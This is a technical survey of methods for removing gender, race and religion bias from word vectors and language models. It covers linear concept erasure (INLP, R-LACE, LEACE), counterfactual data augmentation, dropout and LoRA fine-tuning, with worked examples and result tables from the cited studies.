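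No known study repeats the clustering and neighbour tests on an LLM's activations, although one may exist. Anyone with access to a model's weights could easily run the experiment by subtracting the gender direction, collecting activations for a few thousand occupation and trait words in neutral sentences, and checking whether the words still group by their original bias. They probably would, because the activations of a typical model with seven billion weights have about 4,000 coordinates, and removing one direction leaves all the others in place. Later layers could also rebuild a gender signal from information that correlates with it. The results for LLaMA 7B fit this expectation, since DAMA removed almost all of the gender signal from the model's pronouns but still left a gap of 31.5 points on WinoBias.

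## Erasing everything a linear classifier can read

Gonen and Goldberg could still sort word vectors by gender after Hard Debias, which removes only one direction. The stricter goal of concept erasure is to change the vectors until no classifier of a given kind can predict the protected attribute from them. The main methods, INLP, R-LACE and LEACE, target linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a group based on whether the total exceeds a threshold. The last layer of a neural network is linear in this sense, so erasing gender from its input should stop it from using gender.

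### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It needs a set of vectors, each with a label such as "male" or "female", and works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. With two groups, the classifier has one vector of weights, θ.
2. Project every vector x onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that are at right angles to θ. The classifier then gives all of them the same score.
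3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

The projection in step 2 is the one Hard Debias uses, with θ in place of the gender direction:

x′ = x − [(θ · x) / (θ · θ)] θ

Each round removes one dimension, at right angles to those already removed. The first is probably close to the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Later rounds remove whatever else in the vectors correlates with the labels, so nobody has to identify it in advance.

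The researchers first tried INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. They labelled the 7,500 most male-leaning words, the 7,500 most female-leaning words and 7,500 neutral ones, then ran 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while subtracting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. INLP's advantage therefore came partly from learning the directions from data, not only from removing more of them.

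INLP also did better than Hard Debias on some of the *Lipstick on a Pig* tests. A clustering algorithm no longer split the words by gender, and male and female first names no longer differed significantly in their association with career, science or mathematics words. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and its neighbours' bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of the remaining correlation may again reflect ordinary similarity in meaning.

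For the *Bias in Bios* task, Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions. They computed one vector per biography, applied INLP, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting vectors to predict the profession. In each round of INLP, they trained the gender classifier only on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because gender might otherwise become unreadable across the whole dataset but remain readable among nurses, for example. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over all professions, of the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

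| Input to the classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Summed word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for BERT, but accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The gap also depended less on how many women worked in a profession. For the summed word vectors, the correlation between the two fell from 0.896 to 0.425. In an earlier study that deleted names and pronouns from the biographies, the correlation was 0.71, so much of the gender signal must come from the remaining words.

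### Removing fewer dimensions

The BERT result took 300 rounds, and a BERT-base vector has only 768 coordinates. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) showed that most of this removal was unnecessary. INLP removes the direction that best predicts gender, but removing a different direction would generally do more to prevent prediction.

A four-point dataset from *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) illustrates the difference. Suppose the first coordinate represents seniority, which is unrelated to gender here. The second coordinate is seniority plus 1 for men and seniority minus 1 for women.

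| Person | Original vector | After one INLP round | Second coordinate removed | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior man | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Junior man | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Senior woman | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Junior woman | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for both men and −1 for both women, so the best classifier has weights θ = (−1, 1). INLP removes that direction. The men now lie at 1.5 and −0.5 along the remaining line and the women at 0.5 and −1.5, so a threshold at 1 still classifies three of the four correctly. A second round must remove the only dimension left, which also erases seniority. Deleting the second coordinate from the original data would hide gender in one step and keep seniority.

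R-LACE looks for the best directions to remove by treating erasure as a game between a classifier and a projection:

min over θ, max over P: sum over all n of loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here yₙ is the gender label of vector xₙ. The classifier's weights θ should minimize the prediction error, while the projection P, which may remove at most k dimensions, should maximize it. The set of allowed projections is hard to search because a mixture of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the mixtures, and alternates between improving θ and improving P.

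On GloVe vectors, removing a single direction brought gender accuracy close to 50%, which INLP did not reach even after 20. The results for *Bias in Bios*, with vectors from BERT as pretrained, were similar:

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
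| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. R-LACE thus hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy, and achieved most of INLP's reduction in the gap.

However, the gap barely moved when the researchers first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. Removing one direction then lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. The researchers concluded that the link between readable gender and unequal treatment is not clear-cut. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants fairer decisions, because erasing gender does not guarantee them.

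*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tests an even simpler way to hide gender in word vectors, by projecting out the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, but INLP got better WEAT scores.

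### The LEACE theorem and formula

Belrose and colleagues proved that all groups have the same mean vector if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor gives each vector x a score b + θ · x. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

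The proof in one direction is short. If men and women have the same mean vector, a linear predictor gives both groups the same average score. Because the loss is convex, replacing each person's score with that average cannot raise the expected loss. Everyone then gets the same constant guess, so the best constant guess is at least as good as the original predictor.

For the other direction, suppose that a constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. Small changes to θ then cannot reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to θ is zero. With two groups, this derivative is a non-zero number times the difference between the group means, so the means must be equal.

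Many transformations make the means equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine one (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

μ is the overall mean. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the directions in the whitened data that correlate with the group labels, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With two groups there is only one such direction, and the formula simplifies to

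r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors (assuming it has an inverse). The fraction measures how male or female x looks to the best least-squares predictor. LEACE then moves x by that amount along the line between the two means.

In the four-person example, the men's mean is (0, 1) and the women's is (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2), and μ = (0, 0). The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. This gives

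Σ = [1 1; 1 2], Σ⁻¹ = [2 −1; −1 1], δᵀΣ⁻¹ = (−2, 2), δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 4

For the senior man at (1, 2), the numerator is −2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 2. The fraction is 2/4, so LEACE subtracts ½ × (0, 2) = (0, 1) and leaves (1, 1). For the senior woman at (1, 0), the fraction is −2/4, which moves her up to the same point. Both junior people end at (−1, −1), so the men and the women both have a mean of (0, 0).

LEACE moves each person a distance of 1, so the mean squared change is 1. Deleting the second coordinate moves two people by 2 and leaves the others where they are, so the mean squared change is 2. LEACE changes the data less because it uses the first coordinate to restore the part of the second that is unrelated to gender.

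On *Bias in Bios*, LEACE reduced gender prediction from BERT's vectors to chance by erasing one direction, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. Refitting thus undid most of the improvement in fairness, even though the classifier still had no linear access to gender. The classifier most likely came to rely on other features that help with one gender more than the other.

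### What remains after linear erasure

The theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss, so equal group means do not guarantee that a linear classifier's accuracy falls to chance. Suppose that three men have scores of −1, −1 and 2 on some coordinate, and three women have 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, but guessing "man" for every negative score and "woman" for every positive one is right four times out of six. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks members of one group above members of another. A linear score can still be informative by that measure when the means are equal. In practice, accuracy after LEACE has been close to chance, so this gap in the guarantee may matter little for typical data.

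A bigger problem is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the erased information. If all the women lie at 0 on a line and the men are split evenly between −1 and 1, the means are equal, but squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly. In the GloVe experiments, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and above 90% after R-LACE. Both teams advised users to feed the erased vectors only to linear classifiers. Users can follow that advice in an LLM only at the end, because every earlier layer passes its output to nonlinear layers.

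Several groups have tried to erase nonlinear information too. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applied the R-LACE game to nonlinearly transformed vectors, but its protection against one kind of nonlinear classifier did not extend well to others. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learned a projection that matches the groups' whole distributions, not only their means. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports strong erasure of gender from BERT vectors in profession prediction. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The limited success of the earlier methods fits this conjecture.

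Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit removed. The clearest measurement comes from outside language. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the output of the model's first block. Before the erasure, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this measure (R² = 0.903), and afterward it explained none. After the next attention step, which combines information from different positions, R² was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. No comparable figure is known for gender or race in an LLM, but the same could easily happen when the tokens around the edited one still carry the information.

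The last drawback is that erasure can remove useful information that correlates with the protected attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on tweets by varying how closely sentiment was tied to dialect, which stood in for the writer's race. When both dialects were equally common in happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%, though the gap in true positive rates also fell, from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had come from using dialect as a shortcut, which a fair classifier should not do. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a newer relative of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label while still equalizing the group means.

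### One label per text, many vectors

The experiments on biographies label the single summary vector BERT produces for each biography with the gender of the person described. A causal model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so an eraser that works on all of them needs a label for each token. Karvonen and Marks (2025) point out in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such labels often do not exist.

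Giving every token the gender of the person in the text is a poor substitute. In "The nurse said that she was tired", a causal model's vector for "nurse" can contain at most a guess about this nurse's gender, because "she" comes later. Labelling that vector "female" mainly fits the eraser to the correlation between being a nurse and being a woman. The eraser would then remove some information about the occupation, and might miss how the model represents gender once a pronoun has revealed it. Many other tokens, such as "the", may carry hardly any gender information.

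Grammar avoids this difficulty because every word has a part of speech, and a standard program can tag millions of words automatically. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information when they applied LEACE to causal language models. Their procedure, concept scrubbing, fits LEACE to the first layer and applies it, then passes the altered vectors to the next layer and repeats the process through the last layer. The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, and an eraser fitted to the original vectors may no longer work on them.

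They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens per model and measured how well the models then predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). As a control, they erased the same number of random directions as LEACE removed. They also tried SAL, a simpler method that equalizes the means without LEACE's correction for correlated coordinates.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
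|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The models depend on linear information about parts of speech, since removing random directions hardly affected them. LEACE did less damage than SAL to every model. Even so, the two largest Pythia models ended up worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information alone seems unlikely to cause this, so scrubbing probably damaged other information as well. At some layers, LEACE made the vectors grow without limit until the researchers combined it with SAL.

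This experiment shows that LEACE can run at every layer of a model with 30 billion weights, which INLP could not do without turning the output into gibberish. It provides little evidence about debiasing, however. Erasing binary gender would require removing only one direction per layer, compared with up to 17 for parts of speech, so it might damage the model much less. The researchers called for tests on narrower concepts that also measure the model's behavior. No known study uses LEACE to remove gender or race from every layer of an LLM, although one may exist.

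### Erasing social attributes in large language models

Later tests get around the missing token labels in different ways. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, averaged each sentence's final-layer vectors into one and applied INLP to Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with eight billion weights. They measured bias as the distance of the CrowS-Pairs stereotype score from 50, averaged over gender, race and religion. Applying INLP directly brought almost no benefit. With English training text, the distance fell from 14.2 to 13.6 in English and from 16.9 to 15.3 in French, but rose from 11.4 to 13.3 in German and from 16.1 to 16.7 in Dutch.

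It worked better after a small network had compressed the vectors into a 128-dimensional space shared by the four languages. The distances then fell to between 5.8 and 10.6. However, each test sample had only 40 sentence pairs, so one pair shifts a score by 2.5 points. The compression could also discard much besides bias, and CrowS-Pairs cannot detect that. In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) ran INLP, R-LACE and LEACE alongside other methods on GPT-2 and a Llama model with three billion weights.

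*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) built LEACE into DAMA, the same researchers' method for editing a model's feed-forward weights. They used prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", where the position of the profession word is known, so they did not need a label for every token. LEACE replaced DAMA's partial least squares step, so they no longer had to choose in advance how many directions to remove. The table lists values before and after the edit, on the same measures as for the original DAMA.

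| Model | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 → 0.118 | 0.311 → 0.171 | 33.6 → 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 → 0.098 | 0.322 → 0.159 | 35.0 → 26.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 → 0.084 | 0.333 → 0.157 | 36.8 → 18.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that linear erasure can reduce gender bias in what an LLM predicts. Bias fell on WinoBias as well as on prompts like those used for the edit. But the models lost about half of their factual knowledge of gender, and accuracy on one set of science questions fell by 1.3 to 4.1 points. A variant, 2DAMA, is designed to spare the directions that carry factual gender. It kept somewhat more of this knowledge in all three models (coefficients of 0.187 to 0.209) but left more of the stereotype.

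Other researchers have used LLMs only to produce vectors, as earlier work used BERT. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) applied SAL to vectors from Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) for text from four question-and-answer sites. In the tests based on users' display names, the gap in true positive rates fell from 4.5 to 2.6 points for Stack Overflow and from 5.0 to 2.6 for the mathematics site, but rose from 6.0 to 7.3 for Super User. Scores on the main task fell by less than 1.5 points. So the earlier approach still works on newer vectors, though not on every dataset.

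*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) looked for the part of a model's activations that represents an applicant's race in university admissions decisions. Editing this part reduced bias in admissions. In a small Gemma model, one version of the same edit also cut the bias score by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67, when applied to hiring. In Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights), the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in the new settings. Nguyen and Tan concluded that these models represent race differently across decision tasks, so an eraser fitted to one task may need refitting for the next.

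## Retraining on gender-swapped text or with more dropout

Projection and erasure remove gender information that a model has already learned. Researchers have also tried two methods that change what the model learns. The first, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to the training text, so that "nurse" appears about as often with "he" as with "she". The second raises dropout, a common training setting that randomly disables parts of the network. Both methods change the model's weights, so running the finished model takes no extra computation.

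### How the swapping works

CDA starts from a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". A program searches the training text for words on the list and replaces each with its partner. Take this invented sentence:

*The nurse told her husband that the queen had given birth.*

"Her" becomes "his", "husband" becomes "wife" and "queen" becomes "king". "Nurse" is not on the list, so it stays:

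*The nurse told his wife that the king had given birth.*

The first half serves the method's purpose by showing the model a male nurse. The second half is absurd, but the program can't detect that from a word list. Bolukbasi and colleagues could exempt individual words like "grandmother" from Hard Debias, but here whether a swap makes sense depends on the whole sentence. "Her" causes a smaller problem. It corresponds to "his" in "her husband" but to "him" in "the queen thanked her", so the program also has to identify its grammatical role.

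Researchers can train on the swapped sentences alone (one-sided CDA) or on the originals as well (two-sided CDA). Webster, Wang and colleagues tried both in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020). One-sided training changed their bias measures more but sometimes overshot, linking professions to the opposite gender from before. Rowan Hall Maudslay and others proposed counterfactual data substitution in 2019. This method makes swaps at random instead of keeping both versions, so the text does not grow. Their version also swaps first names, which requires deciding how to pair them, because "Maria" has no obvious male counterpart and names also carry information about age and ethnicity.

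Words for race and religion don't form clean pairs. In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) used sets of three, such as "black", "caucasian" and "asian", or "judaism", "christianity" and "islam". A sentence containing one of these words then has two possible counterfactuals, while sentences about groups outside the set have none. Some of the words also have other meanings, so a swap could turn "She bought a black coat" into "She bought a caucasian coat", or "Asian markets fell" into "Black markets fell". Religious terms often have no counterpart in another religion. Replacing "Christianity" with "Islam" in a sentence about the Pope makes it false, and Islam has no close equivalent of the Pope to swap in.

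### Tests on BERT and ALBERT

Webster and colleagues at Google tested both methods on BERT-large (334 million weights) and ALBERT-large, a related model with only 18 million weights because its layers share them. For counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), they added gender-swapped sentences to English Wikipedia and pretrained both models from scratch on the expanded text. For dropout, they continued pretraining the public models on Wikipedia with a higher dropout rate.

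Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in the network to zero at each training step, so the model cannot rely too much on any one of them. It is usually used to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text instead of learning general patterns. BERT has one dropout rate for attention, which combines information from different words, and another for its hidden activations. Both are normally 10%, but the best results came from raising them to 15% and 20%, respectively. ALBERT normally has no dropout, and 5% worked best.

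The researchers used four kinds of measure. A value of 0 means no measured bias on any of them.

- **Pronouns.** They computed how likely a system was to link "she" to each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession in the United States.
- **Sentence similarity.** A system compared "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" with "A nurse is walking". The researchers correlated the difference between its two similarity scores with the share of women in the profession.
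- **Biographies.** On *Bias in Bios*, they measured how steeply the gap in true positive rates rose with the share of women in a profession.
- **Blanks.** The model completed templates such as "Maria studied ___ at college". The score is the average number of completions per template that the model offered significantly more often for one gender. One version used nouns such as "the poetess" and the other used first names.

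| Measure | BERT, original | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT, original | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Blanks, nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Blanks, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

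Both methods reduced bias on the first two measures, in both models. Neither helped on the biographies, the only test that uses real text and the one closest to a decision about people. Webster and colleagues warned against reading too much into this result because some of the dataset's labels are wrong. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the gains on short templates would help a job applicant. CDA reduced accuracy only slightly, while dropout lowered BERT's F1 score on an ordinary coreference test from 0.93 to 0.88.

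They explain the effect of dropout by suggesting that attention reinforces associations between the words in a sentence, and dropout interrupts this. If the connection between "she" and "nurse" is missing in some training steps, the model has to predict "nurse" from the rest of the sentence more often. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The interruption should also weaken useful associations, which fits the loss of accuracy but does not explain why ALBERT did worse at filling in blanks. The practical advantage of dropout is that nobody has to list the stereotypes or the words in advance.

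CDA did little for names in the main experiment because its word list contained none. In a further experiment, the researchers swapped only names beginning with A to M, then tested BERT on names from both halves of the alphabet. When they replaced each name with one of a random gender, the blanks score fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for the swapped half and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names from N to Z. The benefit therefore extended to names that had not been swapped, but it was much smaller for them.

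The results could also depend on chance, since two pretraining runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce models with different amounts of bias. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes a way to check this with BERT models pretrained from many starting points. It compares applying CDA to each finished model for 50,000 extra steps with applying CDA throughout pretraining, and trains five coreference systems on every resulting model.

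### Where the change happens in the model

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used causal mediation analysis to find the parts of a model that CDA and dropout affect. They applied both methods to BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2 using a small collection of Wikipedia text. For a prompt such as "The engineer said that", they defined bias as

y = P("she") / P("he")

They then replaced "engineer" with "woman" and computed

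total effect = (y after the replacement − y before it) / y before it

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.1 and "he" 0.4 after "The engineer said that", so y is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If both words have a probability of 0.4 after "The woman said that", y rises to 1 and the total effect is (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron (a single coordinate of a layer's activations), the researchers kept "engineer" in the prompt but gave that neuron the value it would have had for "woman". The resulting change in y is the neuron's indirect effect.

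The average total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with CDA and to 1.86 with dropout. The largest indirect effects were in the first two layers, counting the word embeddings as a layer, and the neurons there also changed most. But a lower total effect is somewhat ambiguous. It could mean that the model links "engineer" less closely with "he", or that it links "woman" less closely with "she", which would be a loss of ordinary knowledge.

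The location of gender bias may not carry over to LLMs, since Limisiewicz and colleagues traced it in LLaMA mostly to the middle and upper layers. But they used a different method, which could also explain the difference.

Results on other measures were mixed. CDA lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 56.9 to 55.0, while dropout raised it to 57.6. On one SEAT test of gender, mathematics and the arts, GPT-2's effect size rose from 0.00 to 0.93 with CDA and to 0.82 with dropout. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the effect size rose because SEAT uses names while the debiasing targets pronouns. This cannot fully explain the increase, because dropout does not target any words. The extra training on a small body of text may have caused part of it.

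### Languages other than English

Swapping single words produces ungrammatical sentences in languages where other words must agree with a noun's gender. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, give this Spanish example:

*El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.* → *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta.*

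Both mean "The German engineer is very skilled", but the article, the noun and both adjectives have changed. To make such changes, the researchers' program analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, identifies which other words must change, and produces their new forms.

The third step uses a probability model over grammatical tags such as "feminine, singular":

P(tags | sentence) ∝ product over all linked words i and j of φ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

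Here mᵢ is the tag of word i, and two words are linked if one depends on the other grammatically, as an adjective does on its noun. The factor ψ is high when the two tags follow the language's agreement rules. The factor φ is higher when a word keeps its original tag, so the program changes as little as possible. Once "ingeniera" is feminine, ψ outweighs φ for "alemán" and "experto", so both become feminine too. The verb "es" has no gender to change.

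The program produced the right word forms 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It had trouble with phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) because it could not determine whether both nouns described the same person.

Zmigrod and colleagues tested the effect on bias by training small language models on a million Wikipedia sentences each in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, then comparing the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases, such as "the good engineer" in each gender. Their method reduced the gap by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the difference in log probability fell from 3.7 to 2.0. With simple word swapping, it was about 3.8, and the model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "El ingeniero bueno".

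Galea and Borg (2025), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, used simple swapping on Maltese, which also has grammatical gender. They translated an English word list, which left 193 usable pairs. They checked 200 of the swapped sentences and found grammatical errors in 25.5%. They fine-tuned two Maltese models for five epochs (passes through the text) on 411,000 sentences plus the swapped versions. BERTu was trained only on Maltese, and mBERTu is a multilingual BERT trained further on Maltese. They also tried both methods on the original BERT and multilingual BERT (mBERT) in English.

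| Model | CrowS-Pairs, original | CrowS-Pairs, CDA | CrowS-Pairs, dropout | SEAT, original | SEAT, CDA | SEAT, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English) | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 0.620 | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| mBERT (English) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 1.030 | 0.563 | 0.314 |
| BERTu (Maltese) | 55.4 | 49.2 | 53.9 | 0.530 | 0.460 | 0.737 |
| mBERTu (Maltese) | 51.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 0.540 | 0.462 | 0.345 |

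CDA improved both scores for BERTu despite the errors. For mBERTu, it moved the CrowS-Pairs score from 1.2 points above neutral to 1.2 points below, which is no closer to neutral. The two tests gave conflicting results for CDA on BERT and for dropout on BERTu, so neither method has a dependable effect here. Galea and Borg did not measure the models' performance on other tasks, which the faulty grammar might have harmed.

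Zhou and Lu tested whether English training text could reduce bias in other languages. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, on part of English Wikipedia. They measured bias on translated sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs. Their score is the average absolute difference in log probability between the two sentences in a pair, scaled so that models can be compared.

| Language | Reduction with CDA | Reduction with dropout |
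|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% |

The benefit of CDA was less than half as large in languages other than English. The sentences were machine translations of American stereotypes, so the figures are weak evidence about stereotypes specific to Thailand or Indonesia. Zhou and Lu also measured bias in versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 but did not try to debias them.

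### Retraining a small part of an LLM

Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train fewer weights. Some insert small extra layers, called adapters, and train only those. Others use prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed in front of every input. Both methods keep the original weights fixed. Zhongbin Xie and Thomas Lukasiewicz (2023) studied such methods in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-trained Language Models*. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) list a StereoSet gender score of 60.4 for a GPT-2 model debiased this way, compared with 63.2 for ordinary GPT-2. But they list a language modeling score of 91.0 for the debiased model and only 77.5 for ordinary GPT-2. Debiasing is unlikely to cause such a large improvement,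 so the two sets of scores probably come from different test setups.

*A Trip Towards Fairness* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to LLMs using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The researchers trained less than 0.5% of each model's weights, all in the attention mechanism.

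The training text came from PANDA, 98,000 sentence pairs in which people rewrote a sentence to change the gender, ethnicity or age of those it mentions. For example, "women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping". Training on the rewritten sentences is a form of one-sided CDA that uses human judgment instead of a word list. The table gives StereoSet results before and after debiasing for seven of the ten debiased models.

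| Model | Stereotype score, all | Stereotype score, race | Language modeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 65.7 → 65.1 | 67.0 → 66.6 | 92.0 → 91.2 |
| OPT 350M | 62.8 → 61.9 | 61.7 → 59.7 | 91.7 → 91.8 |
| OPT 1.3B | 66.0 → 64.6 | 66.0 → 63.6 | 93.3 → 93.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.8 → 64.3 | 67.0 → 62.4 | 93.3 → 93.0 |
| OPT 6.7B | 66.8 → 64.5 | 67.4 → 63.3 | 93.6 → 93.4 |
| BLOOM 560M | 58.7 → 58.9 | 56.9 → 58.0 | 89.3 → 90.0 |
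| BLOOM 7.1B | 62.8 → 62.2 | 62.3 → 61.9 | 92.0 → 91.9 |

The method had a small effect on OPT, mostly on race, and almost none on LLaMA and BLOOM. On gender, no OPT model's score fell by more than 1.5 points. BLOOM started out less biased, possibly because its developers selected its training text more carefully, and it still scored better than the debiased OPT and LLaMA models. Ranaldi and colleagues took this as a sign that selecting text carefully may be a better use of effort than debiasing.

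LLaMA's and OPT's performance on a standard set of language tasks hardly changed, but LLaMA's perplexity rose from 153 to 244, meaning it predicted text less well. The study has no comparison with models trained on the original PANDA sentences, so OPT's small improvements could partly come from the extra training itself.

Parihar and colleagues tried to reduce the damage that CDA does to language ability. They suspected that word swapping produces unnatural sentences, which shift the model away from the text it was originally trained on. Their method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words in news commentary, then uses Llama 3 (8 billion weights) to rewrite each sentence with more context. It then discards the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy. To compute this, it samples several rephrasings of each sentence and groups those with the same meaning. The entropy is high when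 the probability is spread over many meanings, which suggests that the model to be debiased would have difficulty processing the sentence. Finally, the method fine-tunes the model to be debiased on the remaining sentences.

| Model and method | Stereotype score | Language modeling score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 |
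| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 |
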